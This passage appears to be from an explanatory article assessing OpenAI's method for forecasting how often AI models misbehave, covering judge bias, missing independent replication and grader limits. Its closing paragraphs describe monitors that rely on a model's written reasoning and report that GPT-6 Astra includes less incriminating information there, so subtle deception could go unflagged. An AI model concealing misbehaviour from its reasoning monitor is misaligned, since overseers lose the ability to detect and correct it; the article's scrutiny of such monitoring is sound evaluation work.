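A public set of prefixes also allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave the same 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, and the two rankings of those models were almost identical. Because every model got the same prompts, differences between the companies' users can't explain the ranking. The judge could still favour models trained like itself,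 a risk Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge. They got nearly the same order with an older OpenAI model as the judge, but the two judges could share that bias.

### Who has checked the results

OpenAI built the models, the graders and the simulation, and it holds the conversation data. But it published the failed comparison with previous rates and corrections that made its own results look worse. One correction improved the Challenging Prompts baseline after the researchers had seen the outcomes, so they don't treat their method's remaining advantage over that baseline in estimating rates (p = 0.047) as confirmed.

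There doesn't appear to be an independent replication. Anyone can make a forecast from WildChat, but only the developer can check it against private traffic. Press coverage such as The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* repeats the company's figures. A related paper, *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), starts from 50 real Claude Code transcripts supplied by AI safety researchers. It uses Petri to recreate each session from the user's first message and asks a judge to compare the result with the original. This tests whether a recreated session looks real, not whether replays predict how often a model will misbehave.

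OpenAI has also found it hard to continue its own checks. It changed the simulation so much after releasing GPT-5.5 that it couldn't fairly compare its ChatGPT forecasts for that model with what happened. It has said it will prioritize such comparisons in future.

Even a successful comparison shows only that the forecast matches the grader's later count. If the grader misses a subtle form of deception, it will miss it both before and after release, and the forecast will look accurate. For many kinds of misbehaviour, the grader relies on the model's written reasoning, which may become less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks produced about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol received. It also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in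 its reasoning. If the monitor still depended on that reasoning, part of the drop in flags could be due to a change in what Astra writes down rather than in what it does.
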